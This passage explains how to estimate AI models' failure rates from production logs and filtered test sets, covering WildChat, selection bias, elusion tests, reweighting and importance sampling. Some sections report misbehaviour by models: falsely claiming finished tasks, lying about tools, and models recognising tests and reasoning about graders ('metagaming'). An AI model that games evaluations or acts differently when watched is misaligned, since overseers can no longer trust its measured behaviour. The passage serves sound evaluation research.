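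A uniform sample can reveal more common failures that nobody thought to look for. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model. A set of prompts that had led earlier models to give hateful or violent replies would be unlikely to reveal it. The researchers consider this encouraging but limited evidence, since it is a single example of a fairly common failure.

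Their audit of about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They conclude that any new kind occurred at most about 3 times in 100,000 conversations. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects every kind of failure that appears at least ten times, which they did not test.

### WildChat

Outside researchers can't draw a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a dataset of about 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations come from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website and agreed to their publication.

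WildChat differs from current ChatGPT traffic in several ways. Its users chose to take part and knew that others might read their conversations, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. The conversations are two to three years old and mostly short. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and that 3% consisted of a single greeting.

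Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The failure rates estimated from these replies were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the conversations came from recent OpenAI traffic. With a 2.44-fold error, a failure that occurs 20 times in 100,000 turns would be forecast to occur about 8 or about 49 times. Some of this error is chance variation in small counts. Extremism failures occurred 4.6 times in 100,000 production turns for GPT-5.4, so even a perfectly representative sample of 100,000 turns would often contain only two or three, or as many as seven.

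WildChat was less reliable for comparing models. When the researchers used it to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, analysed a wider set of five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Their figures differ from those above because they cover different models and failures. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. For failures involving dishonesty or similar misbehaviour, the average error was a factor of 3.6. It rose to 4.0 when the grader could not see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see.

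Sheahan and Carroll also report that errors in forecasts from WildChat were about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related failure, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the other kinds. This figure can't be on the same scale as their 3.6-fold average, because that average covers eight kinds of failure, including these six. The 37 may compare absolute gaps between forecast and production rates, which would be larger for the six anyway because those failures are several times as common as the others. WildChat plausibly does worse on the six, since its old, short chats contain almost no work with tools, but how much worse is unclear.

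WildChat also makes it possible to compare models from different companies, because companies do not share their traffic. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios to test a model's behaviour. The WildChat results and the Petri scores ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

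This agreement is surprising because the two tests use very different material. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mainly reflect common faults, such as overconfidence or following instructions too readily. If so, WildChat results may reveal little about the serious failures that Petri is used to find. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Nobody compared the results for other companies' models with production rates, so the agreement does not show that either test predicts failures in use.

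### How often models recognise a test

Sampling real conversations should also make a test harder for a model to detect. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will underestimate its failure rate in deployment, however well the developer has chosen the items.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 thinks it is being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model to read each conversation and decide whether it was real traffic or a test. They searched the model's private reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched that reasoning for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor the model.

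| Material | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
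| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The model correctly identified almost every conventional test. Its reasoning suggests it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a name like "solution.py". It also misclassified about one in 19 real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

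The table does not include the Challenging Prompts, which also come from real traffic. OpenAI says that tests drawn from real traffic don't have the problem of models recognising them as tests. If that is right, the Challenging Prompts predict failure rates poorly because of how OpenAI selected them, not because the models recognised them as tests.

The results for newer models are less reassuring. In 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so some of the gap may exist because tests come up more often in Astra's reasoning than in theirs, even in real use. OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which a judge comparing Astra's simulated sessions with the originals mistook the simulation for the real one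 42.6% of the time.

OpenAI also repeated its comparison of the two models without the tasks in which either one showed signs of suspecting a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the original result, but a model may suspect a test without putting it into words. If the models are more suspicious of tasks that offer an obvious chance to misbehave, removing those tasks also changes the mixture that OpenAI wanted to measure.

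### What the production rates leave out

All these comparisons treat the measured production rates as the true rates, but those rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, and all use through Codex or the API. They also left out conversations with attached files because their software could not process them.

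The forecasts and the later check excluded the same kinds of conversations, so comparing them cannot reveal any error the exclusions cause. Suppose the included conversations make up 60% of all traffic and have 20 failures per 100,000 turns, while the excluded ones have 60. The simulation could forecast 20 and the later check would confirm it, although the true rate over all traffic is 36. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects where a failure would matter most. The researchers say their rates best represent the filtered traffic.

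The grader creates a similar problem, because GPT-5 decided which replies were failures both in the simulations and in production. OpenAI had checked these graders for its system cards, but measuring very rare failures requires extreme accuracy. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add 10 false failures per 100,000 turns, more than twice the reported rate for extremism. The same false failures would appear in both the forecast and the production rate, making the forecast look more accurate than it is.

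The conversations, the graders and the production results all belong to OpenAI, which also developed the models and the method. Anyone can have a model write new replies to WildChat conversations and publish the failure rates, but they could compare those with production failure rates only if OpenAI released its figures or let an outsider measure them.

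## How to detect that a filter has distorted a dataset

Few developers can compare a test set with failure rates from real use, but most still have the data that their filter removed. The checks below run from least to most effort, starting with one that uses only existing records and ending with one that needs an outside measurement. They use the invented log of one million conversations, in which the new model fails on 18,000. The filter keeps 160,000 conversations, including 4,800 of the failures.

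### Retention rates by group

The easiest check is to compare the share of each group that the filter keeps. This requires a label for each item's group, such as its language or topic, and a record of what the filter removed. Suppose the company labels a random sample of 1,000 conversations by type and finds that the filter kept 80 of 800 everyday conversations and 80 of 200 medical and legal ones. The retention rates are 10% (95% confidence interval 8% to 12%) and 40% (33% to 47%), a difference too large to be due to chance. If every conversation in the log already has a label, the rates are exact, and the company needs intervals only to generalise to other months.

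The intervals matter most for small groups. If the sample contains 10 conversations in Welsh and the filter kept none of them, the true retention rate for Welsh could be as high as 26%. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 100 groups, about five of the 95% intervals will exclude the true rate by chance.

The company should repeat the comparison at several thresholds, as one audit of web filters did with its strict and mild cuts. In the first section's example, the harm classifier kept 0.5% of Portuguese conversations and 2.1% of the others at a threshold of 0.9. Suppose that at 0.5 it keeps 5.5% of the Portuguese conversations and 6.0% of the others. The classifier then gives fairly high scores to Portuguese conversations about as often as to others, but very high scores less often, and a lower threshold for Portuguese would recover the missing conversations. If the fourfold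 gap persisted at every threshold, the classifier might be failing to detect harm in Portuguese, or Portuguese speakers might make fewer harmful requests, and retention rates can't show which explanation is right.

They also miss any selection within a group, such as a preference for blunt questions about overdoses over oblique ones.

### Distances on named features

For a feature with dozens of categories, a single number is easier to use than a long list of retention rates. A common choice is the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which compares two lists of shares. Let P be the shares in the full log and Q the shares in the filtered set:

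1. Average the two lists to get M = (P + Q) / 2.
2. Calculate how far each list is from the average: D(P, M) = Σ p log₂(p / m), and the same for Q.
3. Take the square root of the average of the two results: distance = √(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)).

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. In the example, everyday conversations make up 0.8 of the log and medical or legal ones make up 0.2, while each makes up 0.5 of the filtered set. D is 0.078 for the log and 0.068 for the filtered set. Their average is 0.073, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.27. The filter left the share of conversations typed on a phone at 60%, so the distance for that feature is 0.

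The figure before the square root, here 0.073, is the Jensen-Shannon *divergence*. If someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two sets and then draws an item from it, the divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the item's category gives about the toss.

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, used these distances to build a test set at T-Tech, whose internal language-model platform serves more than 200 applications. They started with about 100,000 queries from a month of traffic and wanted a test set that was varied but also resembled the traffic. These aims conflict because most of T-Tech's queries come from templates. An application may send the same prompt thousands of times with only a name or number changed.

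The table compares three ways of choosing queries. Variety is the average difference in wording between two prompts, and the other columns give the distance from the full pool.

| Method | Variety | Queried model | Prompt length | Service | Task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Greedy (keeps adding the prompt least like those already chosen) | 0.944 | 0.403 | 0.295 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
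| Template-based | 0.953 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

The template-based method masks the variable parts of each prompt and groups near-identical prompts into templates. It then gives each template places in proportion to the square root of its number of prompts, so a template with 10,000 prompts gets ten times as many places as one with 100, not a hundred times as many. Within each template, the method picks the prompts whose variable parts differ most.

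A team that measured only task type would have concluded that greedy selection hardly changed the data, although it drastically changed the mixture of services. For prompt length, the random sample's 0.083 is a baseline, because length can take many values and even a random sample will differ from its source by chance. The template-based method's 0.098 is only slightly worse.

Tsymboi and colleagues conclude that only their method improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness. That seems too generous, because the method's distance of 0.281 for services is slightly larger than the 0.27 in our example, where one type's share rose from 20% to 50%. The drift may be even larger, because the published figures look more like divergences than distances. If 0.281 is a divergence, the distance is 0.53. A random sample of 1,000 items typically has a distance of about 0.01 from its source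 even when a feature has only two equally common values, so a distance of 0.001 across some 200 services would be remarkably low.

Distances measured one feature at a time also miss changes in how features combine. A filtered set could have the right shares of Portuguese and medical conversations but no medical conversations in Portuguese.

### A classifier that tries to tell the sets apart

A classifier can look for differences that nobody thought to list. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

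1. Take equal numbers of items from the two sets and label each item with the set it came from.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(1 / (4n)), where n is the number of test items. With 2,000 test items, this is 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy above 51.8% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The test can work with far fewer items when the difference is large. On machine learning papers from different subject categories, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's neural network detected the difference in every trial, with between 138 and 394 test items. When both samples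 came from the same category, it falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

In the million-conversation example, a classifier that used only the type of conversation would label medical and legal conversations "filtered" and everyday ones "log". It would be right for half of the filtered set and 80% of the log, or 65% overall. Even a perfect classifier could reach only 92%, because the filter also kept 16% of the conversations in a random sample of the log. Comparing the kept conversations with the removed ones avoids this limit. The company also has to keep each conversation in only one part of the split, or the classifier could memorise it.

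An accuracy above 50% proves that the sets differ, but not that the difference affects the failure rate. If the filter's software changed the format of every timestamp, a classifier could reach 100% on two sets with identical failure rates. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) reports a similar effect between C4 and FineWeb, another corpus filtered from Common Crawl. A classifier identified the source of a passage 87% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine learning researchers. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar formatting reduced the classifier's accuracy to 72%. Much of the difference between the two corpora was therefore layout, which can depend on the software that extracts text from web pages rather than on which pages a filter keeps.

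The remaining difference may still matter. Mansour and Heckel also trained small language models on each corpus and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On FineWeb text, the model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 39.2 and the one trained on FineWeb had 34.4. But predicting text includes predicting its layout, so this gap doesn't show how much the difference in content matters.

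A classifier can also miss an important difference. Suppose a filter removes all 18,000 failures and keeps a random 160,000 of the other conversations, so the failure rate drops from 1.8% to zero. Even a classifier that recognised every failure could tell the filtered set from the log with only 50.9% accuracy, because the other 98.2% of the log looks like the filtered set. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, the company would need about 19,000 test conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

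The classifier's individual predictions are often more useful than its accuracy. Reading the 100 conversations it most confidently assigns to the removed set may reveal a phrasing or subject the company has never tracked. But the company has to test the model on some such conversations to learn whether it fails more or less often on them.

### A random sample of what the filter removed

Lawyers face this problem in lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones, using keywords or classifiers to select which emails anyone reads. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident. They refined their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant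 documents, but on average they had found 20%. Since 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, the results would have looked good to anyone who read only those.

Labelling more of the kept conversations would not have revealed the problem, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two logs can contain the same kept conversations even if the model fails on none of the removed conversations in one log and all of them in the other. The company therefore cannot calculate from the kept conversations which log it has.

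The remedy is to label a random sample of the removed items, which lawyers call an *elusion test*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the share of relevant documents among those that nobody reviewed. For the company, elusion is the failure rate among the 840,000 removed conversations. To measure it, the company has the new model answer a random 3,000 of them and has reviewers judge the replies.

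The 840,000 removed conversations contain 13,200 failures, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about 47, an elusion (failure rate among removed conversations) of 1.6%. Scaling the sample up gives an estimate of about 13,200 missed failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9,700 to 17,500. The filtered set has 4,800 failures, so the filter's recall (the share of all failures it kept) is about 27%, with an interval of 22% to 33%.

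An elusion of 1.6% can still mean many missed items, because the removed set is more than five times the size of the filtered one. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in legal document searches, warns that an elusion sample alone can lead people to overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari illustrate the problem with a search for items that make up 1% of a collection. If an audit shows that the missed items are at most 0.5% of the collection, the search may still have missed half of the relevant items.

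The sample also shows which kinds of failure the filter removes. In the example, about 26 of the 47 failures would be everyday requests. Such requests account for 44% of all failures in the log but only 17% of those in the filtered set, so engineers who worked only from the filtered set would see too few of them.

Grossman and Cormack advise mixing the kept and removed samples so that reviewers don't know which items the filter rejected. A reviewer who knows that an item was rejected may expect it to be harmless. Grading errors can also inflate the failure count. Wrongly failing 1% of the acceptable replies would add about 30 false failures to the 47 real ones.

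If engineers use the 47 failures to improve the filter, they need a new random sample to test the improved version. Otherwise they would be testing it on the mistakes they had corrected.

### How large a sample, and what it means to find nothing

Many lawyers use a sample of about 2,400 documents because it guarantees a margin of error of at most 2 percentage points. That guarantee is nearly useless for rare items, since an elusion of 1.6% plus or minus 2 points could mean anything from no missed failures to about 30,000. The actual margin is much smaller when the rate is low, but as Grossman and Cormack point out, nobody can calculate it until reviewers have labelled the sample.

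When the removed items contain very few failures, a random sample of them may contain none. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that this can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the failure rate in this case. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random items contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0.

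If the 3,000 sampled conversations had contained no failures, the limit would be 0.1%, or 840 of the 840,000 removed. The filtered set's 4,800 failures would then be at least 85% of the total. The company would need to sample about 30,000 removed conversations to lower the limit to 84 missed failures.

Grossman and Cormack give an upper limit of 0.23% for a sample of 1,600 with nothing found, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. Their figure is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. That upper limit is about 3.7/n.

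Finding even one relevant item in a sample of what a filter removed considerably raises the upper limit on how many it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider a collection of 100,000 sentences from which a filter removes 70,000, and reviewers check 300 of those removed. If the reviewers find no relevant sentences, they can be 97.5% confident that the filter removed at most 853 relevant sentences. Finding one raises the limit to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

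A better method of choosing which items to label would save relatively little labeling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of labels for any method that guarantees its error rate without assuming where the failures are. Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 840 failures remain among the 840,000 removed conversations, and accepts a 5% chance of claiming this when it is false and a 5% chance of failing to claim it when it is true. Even if there are no failures, the company must label at least 900 of these conversations on average. A simple random sample needs about 3,000.

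A sample of ordinary size gives almost no information about very rare events. Grossman and Cormack estimate that about 617 Canadians receive a cancer diagnosis on a given day. A survey of 2,400 people would almost certainly include none of them and would show only that the national total was below 57,000.

### A measurement from outside

All the checks so far compare parts of the log with each other. An outside measurement of the same population can also reveal errors in the log itself, as the official count of vaccine doses did for the online surveys.

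The company might compare the log with its website's traffic records. If 9% of sessions are in Portuguese but only 5% of logged conversations are, the log was probably missing some Portuguese-speaking users before any classifier ran. To check failure rates, the company could ask a random group of users to let reviewers see all their conversations for a week, including those the log normally leaves out.

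The company should compare the outside figure with its best estimate for the whole log, not with the 3.0% failure rate in the filtered set. Adding the 13,200 estimated missed failures to the 4,800 known ones gives 18,000, or 1.8% of the log. If the outside rate is 2.5%, the filter can't explain the gap between 1.8% and 2.5%, and the company should look at how it stores conversations and grades replies.

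The outside figure can also be wrong or measure something slightly different. Users who agree to a review may avoid sensitive subjects, and a session is not the same as a conversation. A close match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For most quantities a company cares about, no outside figure exists.

### What the log cannot show

Most datasets pass through several filters, and an elusion test covers only the discarded documents it samples. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search, a classifier and human reviewers that each catch 70% of the relevant documents reaching them. Together they catch 34%. Someone who sampled only the documents that the classifier rejected would estimate its recall at 70% and miss the relevant documents that the keyword search had removed. Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling each filter's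 discarded documents separately, which is possible only if those documents have been kept.

Some conversations never enter the log, so they can't be sampled. If the Lisbon woman has switched off her chat history, her question can't affect a retention rate, a distance, a classifier's accuracy or an elusion test. Suppose one conversation in ten is missing for this reason, and the failure rate in the log is exactly 1.8%. The rate over all conversations could be anything from 1.6%, if the model never fails on the missing ones, to 11.6%, if it always does. The true rate is surely far below 11.6%, but the log contains no evidence of how far.

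Other gaps concern features that nobody recorded. Retention rates and distances don't capture these features, and a classifier can detect them only if they leave traces in the text. A random sample from the whole log would still give the right overall failure rate. But if the company doesn't know its users' ages, and their messages don't reveal them, the sample can't show whether the failures mostly affect teenagers.

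## How to build and reweight a test set so that it supports a claim about the population

A test set that holds too many conversations of one kind can still give a correct failure rate for the whole log if the analyst knows every conversation's selection probability and none is zero. The analyst can then give more weight to the kinds of conversation that the filter kept less often.

### Weights from selection probabilities

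An item's *inverse-probability weight* is one divided by its selection probability. In the million-conversation example, the filter kept 10% of everyday conversations (type A) and 40% of medical and legal ones (type B). Each kept type A conversation gets a weight of 10, because it stands for itself and nine that the filter dropped. Each kept type B conversation gets a weight of 2.5.

| | Failures kept | Weight | Estimated failures in the log |
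|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 800 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Type B | 4,000 | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| Total | 4,800 | | 18,000 |

Dividing 18,000 by a million gives 1.8%, the true rate, where the unweighted set gave 3.0%. Statisticians call this the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the selected items. N is the size of the frame, yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the item's selection probability. The estimate is right on average because an item with a probability of 0.1 is selected in one sample in ten and counts ten times when it is.

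Without weighting, the 160,000 filtered conversations estimated the failure rate about as accurately as 123 random ones would. With weighting, they are as accurate as about 170,000 random ones, if the filter chose at random within each type. That is slightly more than 160,000 because the set has extra type B conversations, whose outcomes vary most.

A company that plans ahead can set the selection probabilities itself. In *stratified sampling*, it divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. Suppose reviewers have time to check 2,000 replies and the company draws 1,000 conversations of each type. The selection probabilities are then 1 in 800 for type A and 1 in 200 for type B. If the reviewers find 10 failures in type A and 50 in type B, the weighted estimate is again 1.8%, with a margin of error of about 0.56 percentage points.

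A simple random sample of 2,000 would have a margin of error of 0.58 points, so stratifying hardly improves the overall estimate. It helps much more with type B, where the margin shrinks from about 2.1 points to 1.4.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend random selection with known probabilities for both benchmarks and live traffic. They cite Pinterest, which uses weighted estimates from a daily random sample to track how common rule-breaking content is. For benchmarks, some developers instead pick a small set of questions and use earlier models' results to predict a new model's full score from its answers to that set. A 2025 study that Kawano and colleagues cite found that none of these methods consistently beat the average of a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones.

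### When weights cannot correct the estimate

Reweighting cannot restore a group that the filter never keeps, because the group's weight would be one divided by zero. Suppose the filter drops all 50,000 Portuguese conversations in the log and treats the rest as before. The weights of the kept conversations now add up to about 950,000 instead of a million, which shows that something is missing. Scaling the weights up to a million assumes that the model fails as often in Portuguese as in the other languages. If the failure rate in the other languages is 1.8%, the rate for the whole log could be anything from 1.7% to 6.7%, depending on the rate in Portuguese.

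A fixed cut-off excludes every conversation that scores below it, unless the company adds a random draw that gives those conversations a small chance of selection.

Weighting by type also fails when selection depends on the outcome, as in the earlier example of user complaints. Suppose the filter again keeps 10% of type A and 40% of type B, but within each type it keeps failures at twice the rate of acceptable replies. The failure rate among the kept conversations is 2.0% for type A and 9.5% for type B. Weights of 10 and 2.5 restore the two types to their true shares, but the resulting estimate of about 3.5% (0.8 × 2.0% + 0.2 × 9.5%) is nearly twice the true rate.

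If the company labelled a random sample of the removed conversations, it would find the factor of two and could then give failures half the weight of acceptable replies of the same type.

Kawano and colleagues demonstrate the problem on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants also chose which response to continue the conversation with, and rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a chosen response was only 0.54 times as likely to be sampled as a rejected one, then estimated the average rating as if they had sampled at random.

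Drawing more ratings did not remove the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values far less than 95% of the time, even though the correlation between being sampled and the rating was only about 0.03 in magnitude. The size of the error depends on the share of chosen responses. If that share is about 40%, as the researchers' sampling formula roughly implies, it falls to 26% in the sample, and the estimated average is almost 4 points too low.

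Weighting would have corrected the average in this demonstration, because the researchers knew the selection probabilities and PRISM records which responses people chose. A company whose reviewers mostly see conversations that users complained about lacks both kinds of information.

### An automatic grader for everything and people for a random part

Human labels are expensive, so a company may have an automatic grader judge every reply and ask people to check only some. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines the two:

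estimate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ + (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ

Here fᵢ is the grader's verdict and yᵢ is the human verdict. The first sum covers every item in the frame, and the second covers only the items that people labelled. The second term estimates the grader's average error and removes it. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the *difference estimator*.

For example, the new model answers all one million conversations, and the grader fails 2.2% of the replies. Reviewers then judge a simple random sample of 2,000 replies and fail 42 (2.1%), while the grader failed 50 of the same replies (2.5%). The grader's rate is 0.4 points too high on this sample, so the estimate is 2.2% − 0.4%, or 1.8%. The human labels alone would have given 2.1%. The formula corrects for the sample happening to contain more bad replies than the log does, which we can see because the grader failed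 2.5% of the sample but only 2.2% of all replies.

How much the grader helps depends on how often it is wrong compared with how often the model fails. Suppose the grader catches 16,000 of the 18,000 failures and wrongly flags 6,000 acceptable replies, for 8,000 errors in total. The margin of error then falls from 0.58 points with human labels alone to 0.39. Without the grader, reviewers would have to label about 4,400 replies to get the same precision. If the grader wrongly flagged 30,000 acceptable replies instead, the margin would rise to 0.77, and the company would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

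Few graders can meet this condition for rare failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 replies, even a grader that is wrong once in 1,000 makes the estimate less precise.

A tuned version of the formula multiplies the grader's verdicts by a number, λ, estimated from the labelled items. A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the grader. Kawano and colleagues compared the ordinary and tuned versions on 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types, using Microsoft's phi-4. They looked up phi-4's results on a random tenth of the questions, about 27 per task type, and estimated its accuracy on each type. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

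| Estimate | With another model's answers as the prediction | With each question's past difficulty as the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled results only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| PPI | 10.5 to 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.0 to 8.2 | 7.4 |

A single earlier model's result on a question was a poor predictor of phi-4's result, and using it in prediction-powered inference (PPI) made the estimates worse. The share of some 2,200 earlier models that had answered the question correctly was a better predictor. Tuning PPI protected the estimates from the poor predictions and did not worsen them when the predictions were good, so it seems the safer default.

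Neither version corrects for biased selection of the labelled part. In the PRISM demonstration, the researchers could also use scores from an automatic judge, but these differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while people's ratings differed by 28. Because the judge's errors differed so much between the two groups, and the sample contained the groups in the wrong proportions, PPI would reduce the bias only from about 3.7 points to 3.1 in a sample with 40% chosen responses.

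### Groups with few labels

With about 27 labels per group, even a good estimate for a single group is imprecise. Kawano and colleagues' main proposal is to *smooth* the estimates by pulling each group's figure towards a prediction based on the other groups. The weight on the group's own figure is σ² / (σ² + d), where d is the figure's sampling variance and σ² measures how far true values usually lie from the predictions.

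Suppose the labels give a failure rate of 10% in Welsh, with a standard error of 4 points. The predicted rate is 3%, and true rates are usually within about 2 points of the prediction. The weight on the labelled rate is 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2, so the smoothed rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3% = 4.4%.

In the benchmark study, the best form of smoothing reduced the typical error from 8.2 points to 5.9. On PRISM, it reduced the error in average ratings from 2.5 points to 1.5 across 63 combinations of model and conversation type. Most of the benefit came from good predictions. Pulling the benchmark groups towards a common average, without any predictions, only reduced the typical error to 8.0 points.

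These results are convincing for accuracy and satisfaction, but a safety team should also publish the unsmoothed figure and its interval. If the model really does fail in 10% of Welsh conversations, smoothing hides the group the team most needs to find.

### Oversampling for rare failures

The methods described so far work when failures are common enough to appear in a sample of practical size. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, a company would need a random sample of about 30 million. A product with a billion conversations a year would still produce about 100 such failures. Developers therefore need a way to search the conversations where failures are more likely.

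The simplest way is to oversample risky conversations and weight the results. Suppose 100 conversations in the company's log would lead to dangerous medical advice, and a risk classifier puts 80 of them among its 20,000 highest-scoring conversations. The company reviews 4,000 of those 20,000 and gives each a weight of 5, then reviews 1,000 of the other 980,000 and gives each a weight of 980.

The company should find about 16 failures in the high-scoring part, which gives an estimate of 80 for that part. A simple random sample of 5,000 would probably contain no failures. But the other part holds only 20 failures among 980,000 conversations, so a sample of 1,000 will include one about once in 50 attempts. Over many repeated samples, the company's estimated total would average 100, which is the true number, but a single estimate is usually around 80 and occasionally jumps to about 1,060.

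By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 2,900 failures among the 980,000 low-scoring conversations, even though the company found none in the 1,000 it reviewed. The company can say that the high-scoring part contains between about 45 and 130 failures, but it would need to review many more low-scoring conversations to put a useful limit on the total.

### Importance sampling on inputs and replies

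*Importance sampling* applies the same weights to items that a researcher generates rather than draws from a log. The researcher generates items from an altered distribution, q, in which the rare event is common, and gives each item x a weight of p(x) / q(x), where p is the original distribution. An item that is 50 times as likely under q as under p gets a weight of 1/50.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three very small language models. They fed the models random strings from eight sources, such as English words or Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and source. These probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation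 method could use only 65,536 inputs.

Ordinary sampling at that scale almost always finds no inputs that produce the token. The researchers tried two forms of importance sampling, which search for such inputs, and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers without finding any. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. The better extrapolation method also beat ordinary sampling, while the simpler one was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

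Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs that produce a rare output can fail. Their example is a cryptographic hash function. Its output looks random, so anyone can calculate how often a chosen output should occur, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in practice, importance sampling on inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs, and its estimate drops to zero.

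This approach also requires the exact value of p(x) for every input. Wu and Hilton knew it because they built their inputs from independent random tokens. A chatbot company doesn't know the probability that a user will type a particular message, so it can't calculate a weight for a harmful prompt that its staff invented.

A tester can calculate the weights for replies because a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed request. Testing each request only once can miss almost all the requests that sometimes get a harmful reply. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, only 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74.0% of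 the requests got at least one harmful reply.

To avoid generating so many replies, the researchers altered the model's internal activations so that it refused less often, then weighted the altered model's replies by p(x) / q(x). The results generally matched those from brute-force sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The researchers could estimate a harmful-reply rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, although an ordinary sample of that size would contain a harmful reply only about 5% of the time.

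The comparison provides little evidence about much rarer events, since 10,000 replies contain on average one harmful reply when the probability is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which brute force had found no harmful replies, which removed many of the rarest cases from the check. Their table includes an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, which is too small for any practical test to confirm.

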